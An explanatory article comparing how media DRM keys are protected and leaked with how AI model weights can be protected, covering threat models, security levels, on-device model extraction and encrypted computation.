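# How protecting neural network weights differs from protecting media keys

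## What media keys protect and what model weights are

Digital rights management (DRM) refers to technical measures that let customers play a film, song or game but prevent them from copying it freely. The film and music industries have relied on it since the 1990s. The usual method is to encrypt the work and hide the short decryption key inside the customer's own player. This is an unusual security problem because the customer is both the intended user and a suspected copier. Anderson (2020) remarks in *Copyright and DRM* that the vendor sees the PC's owner as the "enemy".

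Model weights are the numbers, up to a trillion or more, that training produces and that determine what a neural network does. AI developers want to keep them secret. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and says it may be possible to infer it from them.

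Protecting model weights resembles digital rights management (DRM) in that both aim to let people use something without letting them keep it. How far the comparison holds depends on exactly what is being compared and on whose computer runs the model. An attacker-controlled machine is a computer whose owner or operator is the person the secret must be kept from. This includes every disc player in a living room, but normally not a server in the developer's own building.

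### From the device key to the picture

Blu-ray discs are a good example of the media chain because AACS LA, which licenses their protection scheme, AACS (Advanced Access Content System), publishes the specification. According to its *Pre-recorded Video Book* (2019), the manufacturer receives a set of 253 secret device keys for each player or player program. These are built into the player, which uses them to obtain the keys to particular films. Each device key is 128 bits (16 bytes) long, according to AACS LA's *Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012), so the whole set takes up about 4 kilobytes.

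When a viewer inserts a disc, the player reads a block of data from it and uses its device keys to compute another 16-byte number, the media key. It combines the media key with an identifier that consumer recorders cannot duplicate, then uses the result to decrypt the title key. The title key, which the disc factory picks at random, is one kind of content key. DRM engineers use that term for the short secret, usually 128 bits, that decrypts one film or stream.

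The player uses the content key to decrypt the film itself. By Anderson's figures, a film on DVD takes about 4 gigabytes and a Blu-ray disc holds up to 50, so a 16-byte key can decrypt a file about three billion times its size. The result is plaintext, meaning readable, unencrypted data, though it is still compressed. A decoder expands it into pictures and sound and sends them to the screen, often over a cable with its own encryption scheme, HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection). The protection ends once the film is shown, because a camera or recorder can capture anything a person can see or hear, a gap known as the analog hole.

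In the basic design that Anderson describes for online sales, the seller encrypts the film once and sends each customer a small licence. The licence contains the content key, encrypted under a key unique to that customer, along with a statement of what the customer may do with the film. Only the licence differs from one customer to the next.

How much an attacker gains depends on the type of key. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, compared the types while the attacks on AACS were under way. A title key opens a single film, while a device key opens every disc that the player can open. The player also computes processing keys from its device keys as an intermediate step. A processing key can open anything from one disc to all of them, depending on how the publisher has chosen the keys for its discs.

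### Hiding a key in software

A hardware player can keep its keys inside a chip, but a player program on a PC has no such place for them, because the owner can halt the program at any point and read its memory. White-box cryptography is software that decrypts with a built-in key and tries to hide that key from someone who can inspect and change everything the software does. Chow, Eisen and two colleagues, most of them at the Canadian company Cloakware, introduced the idea in 2002. Their paper *A White-Box DES Implementation for DRM Applications* describes a version for DES, an older encryption standard.

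Conventional cryptography assumes an attacker who knows the algorithm and can feed it chosen messages, but can't see its internal workings. Chow and colleagues instead assume an attacker who has the program and controls the computer it runs on. This attacker can trace every instruction, read intermediate results and keys in memory, and alter an intermediate result to see what changes.

Their defence is to dissolve the key into lookup tables and then to scramble the tables. Suppose that decryption consists of a step X followed by a step Y, with the key already worked into both. The designer picks secret reversible scramblings F, G and H and ships two altered tables:

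X′ = G ∘ X ∘ F⁻¹  and  Y′ = H ∘ Y ∘ G⁻¹

Here ∘ means "applied after". When the program runs the tables in order, G and its inverse cancel:

Y′ ∘ X′ = H ∘ (Y ∘ X) ∘ F⁻¹

The program therefore computes the right result, apart from the outermost scramblings, and the true intermediate value never appears in memory. If X is reversible, an attacker learns nothing useful from its altered table alone, because every reversible step would fit it equally well, so the attacker has to compare tables. A table with a 32-bit input needs more than four billion entries, so designers have to build networks of smaller tables, and even these are much larger and slower than ordinary encryption.

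Chow and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof of security and that an attacker can use the installed program to decrypt without ever finding the key. Copying the whole protected program and using it unchanged is now called code lifting. Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues (2020) regard it as a central threat in *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography*. They also report that attackers extracted the key from every white-box program submitted to public competitions in 2017 and 2019, mostly within days or weeks. Three of the 2019 entries were still unbroken when the contest ended, but attackers extracted their keys a few weeks later.

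One proposed remedy for code lifting is to make the program very large, and useless if any part is missing, so that it is hard to pass around. Model weights are already very large. But the scrambled tables do not work for weights, because the processor must read weights as ordinary numbers to calculate with them.

### Three keys that got out

DRM's record against determined attackers is poor. Studios began selling DVDs in 1997 under a scheme called CSS (Content Scramble System). In September 1999, according to the Second Circuit's *Universal v Corley* (2001), a Norwegian teenager named Jon Johansen and two collaborators extracted the player keys from a licensed player program. Near the end of that year, hundreds of websites were offering his decryption program, DeCSS. The cipher was also weak. Anderson puts its nominal key at 40 bits and its effective strength at 16. AACS had far stronger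 cryptography but held up little better. Early in 2007 a forum member published a processing key that apparently opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on the market, because of a quirk in how publishers had chosen their keys. The key was a single 128-bit number, and the blog Freedom to Tinker described the licensing body's apparent attempts to shut down the websites that printed it. New discs that rejected the leaked keys were due in shops that May. CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) recounts that the Antiguan company SlySoft updated its copying program to handle them days before they arrived, apparently with a key from another player that it had been holding back. HDCP had a more serious leak when an unknown person posted the master key from which the central authority generates every device's private key. Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010) dates the posting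 to September 2010.

It is debatable how much the HDCP leak mattered in practice. CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* called the system "a dead letter" for security. Intel, which created HDCP, confirmed that the key was genuine, but its spokesman told reporters that a pirate would have to build the key into a chip, which he called difficult and costly (CBS News, *Intel: Leaked Copy Protection Code is Genuine*). The industry did move to a second version of the protocol, which Cryptography Engineering's *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012) describes as a replacement that uses standard encryption.

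The keys that leaked from CSS and AACS were tiny, but they were enough to decrypt films because everything else needed was already public. Anyone could buy the encrypted film in a shop.

### From the weight file to the answer

A model has a chain of its own. It begins with a file, whose size is easy to estimate:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter here means one weight. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, a model with one trillion parameters fills 2 terabytes, as much as 40 full Blu-ray discs. Engineers can store each weight in fewer bits, a technique called quantisation, with some loss of quality. At eight bits per weight the file takes up 1 terabyte, and at four bits half a terabyte. RAND similarly put the storage needs of frontier models in 2024 in the terabytes and expected them to grow substantially.

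A careful operator keeps the weights file encrypted on disk. To start the model, a server obtains the decryption key, typically 16 or 32 bytes, decrypts the file and loads the plaintext weights into the processors' memory. When a user sends a question, the processors use the weights to produce an answer piece by piece, and only the answer goes back to the user. The weights stay in memory, unencrypted, for as long as the model is in service, whereas a player can decrypt a film one section at a time and discard each section after showing it.

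| Step | Film on Blu-ray | Size | Large model | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret that opens many files | Device keys | 253 × 16 bytes, about 4 kB | Master key of a key server or chip, where there is one | Typically 16 or 32 bytes |
| Key to the one file | Title key (content key) | 16 bytes | Decryption key of the weight file | Typically 16 or 32 bytes |
| Protected file | Encrypted film | Up to 50 GB | Encrypted weights | 2 TB (a trillion parameters, 16 bits each) |
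| Plaintext during use | Film, a stretch at a time | A small part of the film at any moment | Weights, all the time | 2 TB |
| What the user receives | Pictures and sound | The whole film | Answers | A few kB per page of text |

Weights resemble two different rows of the media column. They are like the film in that they are a very large file that was expensive to make, and like the device key in that the machine needs them to produce something but the user never needs to see them. Someone who buys a film has to receive the film itself, whereas someone who asks a model a question only needs to receive the answer. RAND similarly observes that most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full weights, so a developer can put a narrow interface in front of them.

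Anyone who argues from the fate of "DRM secrets" therefore has to specify whether they mean films or keys. Films leak because people have to watch them, and cryptography cannot stop a viewer from recording the screen (the "analog hole"). Weights have no such hole because they are never displayed, although a model's answers can help a rival train an imitation, which is a different kind of loss. Keys have leaked because manufacturers put them on machines that attackers controlled and because 16 bytes fit into a forum post. Two terabytes of weights do not fit into a post, and many models are never put on an attacker-controlled machine. In one respect, however, the developer is worse off with stolen weights than AACS LA is with a leaked device key. AACS LA can revoke the key so that it cannot open anything released later, while stolen weights work by themselves and need nothing that the developer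 could withhold.

The closest counterpart to a content key is the short key that decrypts the weight file. If an attacker obtains this key, the harm depends on whether they can also get the encrypted file, which varies with where the model runs.

### Three places to run a model

The largest models most often run in data centres that the developer owns or on rented machines that it controls. Customers reach the model over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The encrypted file, its key and the plaintext all stay on the developer's side. Software companies can sell programs this way, although studios cannot do the same with films. Anderson suggested as early as 2008 that software as a service might be the ultimate copy protection. That is a little too optimistic for weights, because the servers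 have to be online around the clock, and RAND points out that this limits how far a developer can isolate them. The attacker is an intruder or a disloyal employee, who must first get into the developer's systems.

A developer may also place the model on a customer's or partner's machines. A cloud company might host it for resale, or a bank might insist on running it in its own server room so that client data never leaves. The people with physical access to the hardware then work for someone else. The developer can rely on the contract or ask for an enclave, a part of a processor that keeps code and data encrypted or isolated from the rest of the machine, including its operator. Whether such a machine counts as attacker-controlled depends on how far the developer trusts the partner and on who else might have got into the partner's systems.

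A model that runs offline on a phone or laptop needs both its weights and the means to decrypt them on the device. The device's owner therefore has everything needed to decrypt the weights, as the owner of a Blu-ray player does for a disc. The history of CSS and AACS applies most directly to this case. Two terabytes of weights will not fit in a phone's memory, though, so the model a developer ships to consumers is much smaller and seldom its most valuable one.

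## Who must hold a copy and who tries to take one

Every television, phone and disc player that shows a film needs the means to decrypt it. There are many millions of these machines, and the studio doesn't choose their owners. A single owner who extracts a key or an unencrypted copy can share it with everyone else.

The weights of a hosted model can be kept in far fewer places than a media key. Even a popular service that needs many servers can keep them all in a few buildings that the developer owns or rents. A rival who trains an imitation on the model's answers, a method called distillation, never obtains the weights themselves.

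### Few sites and few people

RAND advises developers to gather all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on it. This takes some discipline because staff use the weights for further training, experiments, the company's own work and the public service, and RAND treats each of these as a separate environment to protect. A forgotten copy on a less secure server can let a thief bypass the protections on the others.

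The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about how many employees should have access. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Sella Nevo, who led the study, gave a simple calculation in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). Suppose that a chief executive is 98% confident in each of 50 employees, and that all 50 can read the full weights. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of them leaks is

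0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

which leaves a 64% chance of a leak. With ten such employees it drops to about 18%. The 98% is only an assumption, and employees may not act independently, but the calculation does show why it pays to limit access. Most staff can work through a software interface that lets them use the model without copying it. A studio can't do the same, because it can't cut its audience to ten people it trusts.

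A developer's algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper, are harder to gather in one place than its weights. They are spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' memories, and an employee can give them away in conversation. They are also valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists 44 ways for an attacker to obtain these insights. Experts consulted for the study rated those that rely on people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Algorithmic insights are more like media keys than weights are, because they are small, easy to pass on and present in many places.

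### Hobbyists, criminals and states

In the best-known DRM cases, such as the CSS and AACS leaks, the attackers were individuals or small groups. They didn't need large budgets, because they could work on machines and discs sold in ordinary shops. Most of them published what they found, though SlySoft, which sold copying software, apparently held a key back.

Anyone who wants a hosted model's weights must first gain access to them. RAND lists 38 ways to do this, called attack vectors, in nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as exploiting unpatched software or using stolen passwords. Others include bribery, extortion, getting someone hired at the company, and armed break-in. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38, though not necessarily against AI developers. RAND judges eight of them feasible only for state-level attackers.

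RAND sorts attackers into five grades by resources and skills, and defines a security level for each. A system at a given level can probably stop most attacks from that grade and the grades below it.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Basic access control, multifactor authentication |
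| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which the top nations can mount more than 100 times a year | Special hardware at external interfaces, four independent layers |
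| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Complete network isolation of weights outside production use, eight independent layers |

The people who broke CSS would probably sit in one of the first two rows of this scale, yet they defeated a scheme that a whole industry had adopted. Having the player made up for their lack of resources. Hosting a model denies hobbyists that kind of access, but it does much less against a state that can bribe an employee or tamper with a supplier's software. The developer of a hosted model therefore has fewer attackers to worry about than a studio does, though some of them are far more capable.

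It is uncertain whether any developer can keep out the strongest attackers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nevo also considers the software and hardware that models run on less secure than ordinary computing infrastructure. For example, the built-in software of AI processors usually gets no independent security audit.

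### Why a state might keep quiet

A hobbyist who breaks a DRM scheme can win admiration by publishing the key, but a state that published stolen weights would give its rivals the same model and alert the victim, who would then look for how the thief got in. The state might then lose the use of a software flaw that it exploits elsewhere. According to RAND, well-resourced attackers invest in flaws in widely used software because they can exploit them in many operations, but each use risks exposing the flaw. By staying silent, the state may also keep its access until the next model is ready.

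Theft of model weights is harder to detect than theft of a DRM key. When someone posts a DRM key online, the owner can see that it has leaked. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never learn that a second copy exists unless it notices the intruder or finds traces in its logs.

One long intrusion of this kind began in 2019, when attackers whom investigators linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service put a backdoor in updates from SolarWinds, a software supplier. According to Nevo, 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers singled out more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. The attackers had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

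The public record is a poor guide to how often states steal weights. RAND mentions one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Those leaks became known because the files appeared online, which a state would avoid. No state theft has been confirmed, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened.

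A state that steals the weights and keeps them secret limits the harm in one way, because it also keeps them from criminals and most of the developer's competitors, whereas anyone could use DeCSS. This is more reassuring to a developer worried about widespread copying than to one worried about what one capable government might do with the model.

### What one theft is worth

A stolen device key unlocks films from many studios, whereas stolen weights give the thief only one developer's model. To get the next model, the thief must steal again or have kept access until then.

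A stolen model is complete, and the thief can use it for any number of tasks. The thief of a device key still needs a disc for every film, and a pirated film can only be watched. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. This is negligible next to the cost of training. Nevo adds that the developer can no longer monitor the model once someone else runs it, and that the thief can retrain it to remove its built-in restrictions.

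Losing a model's weights affects fewer assets than losing a device key, but does more damage to each one. Keeping models separate limits how much one break-in exposes, provided that the developer doesn't store them all behind the same access controls.

### Models on phones and in browsers

The advantage of few copies disappears when a developer ships the model to its users. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that carried their own machine-learning models. Of these, 602 apps (41%) did not encrypt their models at all, so anyone who downloaded the app could take them. On Google Play, 26% of the model-carrying apps encrypted their models, compared with 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant, one of the Chinese stores. Of the 6,522 models, 4,254 (65%) had no encryption. The paper prints 77%, but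 its own counts don't support that figure.

Sun and colleagues ran apps with encrypted models on phones they controlled and recovered models from 66% of the apps. They deliberately used simple methods and ready-made tools, and they regard the result as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do.

The study also found something like the device-key problem. App makers often buy models from specialist suppliers, so the same model turns up in unrelated apps. Eighteen of the recovered models appeared in a total of 347 apps. In 60 cases, different companies were using the same model licence, and in one case 12 companies shared one, which suggests that some of them had not paid. If so, these companies may not have needed to extract the model, because they could have copied it in encrypted form along with the software that decrypts it, as in code lifting.

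These figures are now history, and most of the models did narrow jobs such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. Later research gives a more mixed picture:

- Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tried out published attacks and defences on real-world models and found that they may work less well than the original papers report.
- *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering models from compiled programs, cites an automated tool that could take models from mobile apps and successfully run 82.73% of them.
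- Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI on phones, consider attacks on shipped models comparatively practical, because attackers can study the app on a device of their own. But they call theft "far from trivial" where developers use their own encryption and software frameworks.

These findings are compatible, because the high success rate describes a sample of apps, while Huang and colleagues consider cases where a developer has made an unusual effort. Such effort makes an attack harder, as it did for white-box cryptography, but it doesn't change who controls the phone. Researchers take the problem seriously. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 papers on models that run on users' devices and found that about half of the proposed defences dealt with theft of intellectual property, compared with roughly a quarter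 of the attack papers.

Language models, like face recognisers, are now stored on users' devices. In May 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Hanff published *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* on his website, That Privacy Guy. He reported that Google's browser was storing the weights of a small language model, Gemini Nano, on users' computers without asking. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* says that its reporter found the file on a Mac, in a folder that the system normally hides. The file, "weights.bin", took up a little over 4 gigabytes.

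The number of copies is unclear. Hanff described Chrome as the default browser of two billion people, but not all of them have the file. TechBriefly (2026) reported that he didn't find it on his second Mac or on a colleague's laptop. Google told the press that Chrome removes the model when a device runs short of resources, and that since February 2026 users have been able to delete it in the settings. Even if only 1% of those two billion people had the file, there would be 20 million copies. Someone who finds the file would still need suitable software and knowledge of how the model is built to run it outside Chrome. Still, Google has put these weights on computers that belong to other people, as studios do with their films.

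A developer may accept the risk for a model as small as the one in Chrome. A two-terabyte model would be about 500 times as large. A developer can also avoid the problem by letting anyone download the weights, which leaves no secret to protect. Google does this with Gemma, its family of open-weight models. Huang and colleagues mention two versions of Gemma 4 built for phones.

### Models on a customer's premises

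Installing a model on a customer's own servers can be riskier for the developer than shipping it to phones, because a bank or government department may be able to run a far larger and more valuable model than a phone can. The developer also depends on the customer to guard the building and vet the staff. An attacker who finds the developer too well defended can instead target the customer with the weakest security.

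Nevo's calculation shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of the developer's employees can read the weights, and that we are 98% confident that each won't leak them. The chance of at least one leak is then about 33%. If the developer installs the model at ten customers, and five administrators at each can also read the weights, 70 people have access and the chance of a leak rises to about 76%. A developer can try to shut the administrators out by running the model inside an enclave, but the risk then depends on how secure the enclave is.

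Even without an enclave, weights in a customer's server room are somewhat easier to protect than media keys in a viewer's living room. The developer knows who its customers are and can choose them, inspect their security and sue them if they break the contract. It can also put a different hidden watermark in each copy to help identify the source of a leak. Studios have a similar relationship with cinemas, which are far fewer than home viewers and have a business to lose. But a contract only deters people who expect the developer to find out. It does little against a foreign intelligence service that has secretly broken into the customer's network.

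## Why weights must be readable while the model runs

An ordinary processor can't do useful arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so a machine has to decrypt a model's weights before it can run the model. A film player has the same problem with its key, but most of the solutions DRM engineers have found don't work for weights, because a player only has to hide a few bytes.

### How a model produces one token

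A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, is small and no longer new, but it is a convenient example because much of the recent research on encrypted computation uses it as a test case.

The software turns the latest token into a list of 4,096 numbers, which passes through 32 layers. In each layer, the processor multiplies the list by several matrices of weights. One of these matrices has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million weights. The processor also reads stored results from earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to calculate them again, as Yu, Soto and colleagues explain in *Cachemir* (2026). Each layer produces another list of 4,096 numbers for the next layer. After the last one, the processor calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks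 a token and repeats the process with it.

Nearly every weight takes part in producing every token. The processor chip can hold only a small fraction of them at a time, so it has to fetch them from the memory beside it:

data read per token = active parameters × bytes per parameter = 8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB

The processor reads about 16 gigabytes of weights for each token, which is a word or less. A page of 375 words takes about 500 tokens, so the processor reads 8 terabytes, enough to fill 160 Blu-ray discs of 50 gigabytes each. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, can read 3.35 terabytes per second, according to *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Reading the weights therefore takes at least 4.8 milliseconds per token.

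Many larger models contain parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token, so only some of their parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. At one byte per parameter, the processors read about 37 GB for each token. The next token may need different experts, though, so the machine has to keep all 671 GB ready.

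Operators read less data per token by batching, which means serving many users at once. The processor reads each weight once and applies it to every user's list of numbers before it moves on. With 64 users, Llama-3-8B produces 64 tokens for the same 16 GB, or a quarter of a gigabyte each. The saving levels off once the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Batching leaves the weights just as exposed, because the processor still works through the plaintext model at every step.

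### A player's secret is small

A film player has to hide only its keys, since the viewer is entitled to see the film. It uses the 16-byte content key in one small routine, the cipher, which for Blu-ray is AES (Advanced Encryption Standard). An ordinary software version of AES needs 4,352 bytes of tables and about 300 operations to process a 16-byte block, according to *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* (Chow, Eisen and colleagues, 2002).

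A manufacturer can put such a routine in a separate chip, or accept a slow but well-hidden version in software. Chow and colleagues suggest using the slow version to decrypt other keys, which takes a negligible share of the computing time. A model has no small routine of this kind, because it uses its weights in nearly all of its arithmetic. A method that makes each use of a weight ten times slower therefore makes the whole model about ten times slower.

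### Hiding a key in 770 kilobytes

White-box AES works by merging the key into tables. AES combines each byte x of the data with a byte k of the key, then replaces the result with another byte, which it looks up in a fixed, public table S. Chow and colleagues merge the two steps into one new table:

T(x) = S(x ⊕ k)

Here ⊕ means bitwise addition without carrying. The program contains 160 of these tables, 16 for each of the ten rounds of AES, and the key no longer appears in it explicitly. The tables alone don't protect the key, because S is public and an attacker can find k by comparing T with S. The designers therefore add the secret scramblings described earlier, which cancel out from one table to the next.

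A single table for the whole cipher would reveal only its inputs and outputs, but it would take up about 5.4 × 10³⁹ bytes. The network of small tables takes up 770,048 bytes, 177 times as much as the ordinary version, and needs 3,104 lookups per block.

Chow and colleagues expected this protection to last only for a time. They estimated that at least 2⁴⁸ combinations of scramblings could have produced any given table, and that a computer of the day could try them all in about three days, though the attacker would still have needed a way to recognise the right one. But in 2004 Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi found a way to recover the whole key in about 2³⁰ steps (roughly a billion), which a home computer can easily manage. In 2016 Joppe Bos and three colleagues extracted keys from a range of published white-box programs without needing to work out how each one was built.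 Attackers eventually extracted the key from every entry in the public contests of 2017 and 2019, which suggests that later designers have not solved the problem.

Even an unbreakable white-box AES would not protect the weights on a machine the attacker controls. A developer could encrypt the weights and have the AES program decrypt each block just before the processor needs it, much as a player decrypts a film. But each weight has to be in plaintext when the processor multiplies by it, so an attacker could collect the weights at that point without ever finding the key. The method would also add a lot of computation. Llama-3-8B's 16 GB of weights fill a billion blocks, so decrypting them all once would take about 3.1 trillion lookups, while the model itself needs only about 16 billion multiplications and additions per token. Batching would spread the decryption work over many users, and dedicated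 circuits can run ordinary AES much faster.

The developer might instead turn the weights into tables. The table for an 8-bit weight would list its product with each of the 256 possible 8-bit inputs. At two bytes per product, each table would take up 512 bytes, compared with one byte for the weight, so a trillion-parameter model would grow from 1 terabyte to 512. This is impractical, and even if it were practical, a thief could copy the tables and use them.

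### Copying the program whole

Chow and colleagues argued that a key is worth hiding even from someone who can run the program that uses it. An attacker who can only keep using a machine that is already compromised does relatively little damage. The damage is serious if the attacker publishes the key, or software that contains it, because this defeats the protection on everyone else's machines.

Hiding the key doesn't prevent code lifting, and Alpirez Bock and colleagues consider a white-box program that protects only its key to be of no real use in most applications. DRM designers have tried making the program very large, and marking each copy so that they can trace it. Chow and colleagues proposed that the player scramble data before passing it to the cipher, in a form that only that copy of the cipher can decode. An attacker who lifts the cipher alone can't use it on ordinary data, and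 has to lift the surrounding parts of the player too. A stronger remedy is to bind the program to a particular piece of hardware, so that it works only when that hardware is present.

Binding also has theoretical support. Alpirez Bock and colleagues constructed an artificial cipher that is secure in normal use, but an attacker who has any white-box version of it can extract the key, however cleverly that version is made. The same cipher can be protected if the program depends on a suitable hardware component. This example rules out a general method for turning every secure cipher into a secure white-box program without hardware, though it doesn't prove that AES has the same weakness.

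With model weights, code lifting is the whole problem. White-box cryptography hides a small secret inside a larger program, whereas with a model the large object is itself the secret. Let M be the original model, and let P be a disguised version of it that gives the same answers:

P(x) = M(x) for every input x

If P runs on the customer's machine without outside help, a copy of P will run on any similar machine. A thief who copies P gets a program that produces exactly the same outputs as M, so the thief doesn't need to recover the original weights. Even mathematically perfect obfuscation would not prevent this.

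Disguising the model could still make it harder to change. A thief may want to retrain it, and ordinary matrices are easier to retrain than an unintelligible program. But even with a good disguise, the thief could use the model as it stands.

The argument assumes that P needs no outside help, so a developer can try to make the model depend on something that the copy lacks. A simple way is to add a licence check, so that the model answers only if the user presents a valid permission. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, point out that someone with full access can find and delete this check, leaving the original model. They propose building the check so deeply into the calculation that removing it would destroy the model. They say that current software methods for doing this add almost no overhead but have no provable security.

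Indistinguishability obfuscation is a stronger method, but so far only in theory. It would rewrite programs so thoroughly that, if two equally long programs did the same thing, nobody could tell their rewritten versions apart. Cheng and colleagues prove that if this works for neural networks, a developer can build a model whose permission check an attacker can neither remove nor fool with reasonable effort. However, Alpirez Bock and colleagues describe the known constructions as tremendously inefficient, and attackers have broken white-box ciphers inspired by them.

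### Different numbers, same model

Two small matrices show how someone can change all the stored numbers of a model without changing what it does. Suppose that a tiny network multiplies its input x first by A and then by B. Semicolons separate the rows:

A = [2, 0; 1, 3]  and  B = [1, 1; 0, 2]

For the input x = (1, 2), the first step gives (2, 7) and the second gives (9, 14). The owner now picks a secret matrix R that has an inverse:

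R = [1, 1; 0, 1]  and  R⁻¹ = [1, −1; 0, 1]

The owner ships these two matrices instead of A and B:

A′ = RA = [3, 3; 1, 3]  and  B′ = BR⁻¹ = [1, 0; 0, 2]

With the same input, the first step now gives (9, 7), but the second still gives (9, 14). This works for every input because R and its inverse cancel:

B′A′ = BR⁻¹RA = BA

Someone who steals A′ and B′ can't tell what A and B were, because each possible invertible R implies a different original pair. But the thief doesn't need the originals, because A′ and B′ give the same answers at the same speed. A′ and B′ are also ordinary matrices, so the thief can retrain them in the usual way.

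Chow and colleagues used the same algebra in their white-box version of DES, where they replaced one matrix with two whose product is the original. This helps protect the short key that an attacker wants to recover from DES, but neural network weights have no shorter secret behind them to protect.

Real networks apply other operations between some of their matrices, which limits the choice of R, but engineers still use the trick. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a method called QuaRot, which builds rotations into neighbouring weight matrices of Llama-3-8B. The rotations are meant to even out a few extreme values that would increase the computation needed under encryption. Rotations that can be merged into the weights in advance add no work while the model runs.

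### Calculating on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers. Given encrypted forms of a and b, the computer can produce an encrypted form of a + b or a × b without learning either number. A neural network's computation is mostly addition and multiplication, so a machine could in principle run a model without ever decrypting its weights. A thief who copied the encrypted weights would still need the decryption key to read them.

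Computing on encrypted numbers is slow, partly because each number allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the computer has to refresh it, and refreshing takes a long time. When Yu and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on encrypted questions, each layer took 3.02 seconds per token, including 1.78 seconds for refreshing. Programmers also have to replace functions such as exponentials with approximations built from additions and multiplications. This did little harm to the model's answers on a test of recognising paraphrases, where the approximated model scored 71.57%, against 71.32% for the original.

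The table compares recent results for Llama-3-8B with the time the same processor needs to read the weights from memory once. Ordinary computation takes at least that long, so the slowdowns in the table are upper estimates.

| Source | Task | Processor | Encrypted | Reading the weights once | Slowdown, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Writing one token | One A100 | 97 s | 7.8 ms | About 12,000 times |
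| Fan and colleagues | Processing a question of 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 s | 4.8 ms | About 77,000 times |
| You and colleagues | Processing a question of 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s | 4.8 ms | About 20,000 times |

You et al. reduced the time for the question to 25.3 seconds with eight H100s. At the speed Yu et al. measured, a 500-token page would take more than 13 hours.

These figures probably understate the computation needed to protect weights. All three systems encrypt the user's question to keep it private from the company that runs the model, but leave the weights in plaintext on the server. Fan and colleagues state that they don't try to protect the weights. Encrypting the weights is the other common arrangement, according to *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025). It requires more work, because the first layer's results come out encrypted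 even if the question was readable. From then on, the processor has to multiply encrypted numbers by encrypted weights. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) reports that such multiplications take substantially more computation than simpler encrypted operations. Memory is also a problem. Even as plaintext, the weights of Llama-3-8B grow from 16 GB to hundreds of gigabytes once Yu and colleagues convert them to the format that encrypted calculation needs.

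Someone also has to decrypt the answers. A customer who held the key could decrypt the weights too, so in the scheme that Cheng and colleagues describe, the model's owner keeps the key and decrypts each result for users who have permission. Cheng and colleagues report that the method often slows computation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, and they consider it infeasible for full-scale language models. Even if it were fast, the customer's machine would depend on the owner for every answer, which would defeat much of the purpose of running the model locally.

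Encrypted computation is improving quickly. *CryptoTensors* (2025) still cited several minutes for one pass through a model of about 100 million parameters. BERT-base, an older language model of roughly that size, took 602 seconds on an A100 with a method called THOR, and a method from You and colleagues cut this to 24.6 seconds. But another improvement of about 25-fold would still leave Llama-3-8B hundreds of times slower than normal, and frontier models are far larger.

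The other approach, multiparty computation, splits each weight among several computers so that none of them can read the model alone. Suppose a weight is 37, there are two computers, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. One computer could hold 58 and the other 79, which add up to 137 and wrap around to 37. Each share looks like a random number. The computers can add secret numbers by working on their own shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply two secret numbers.

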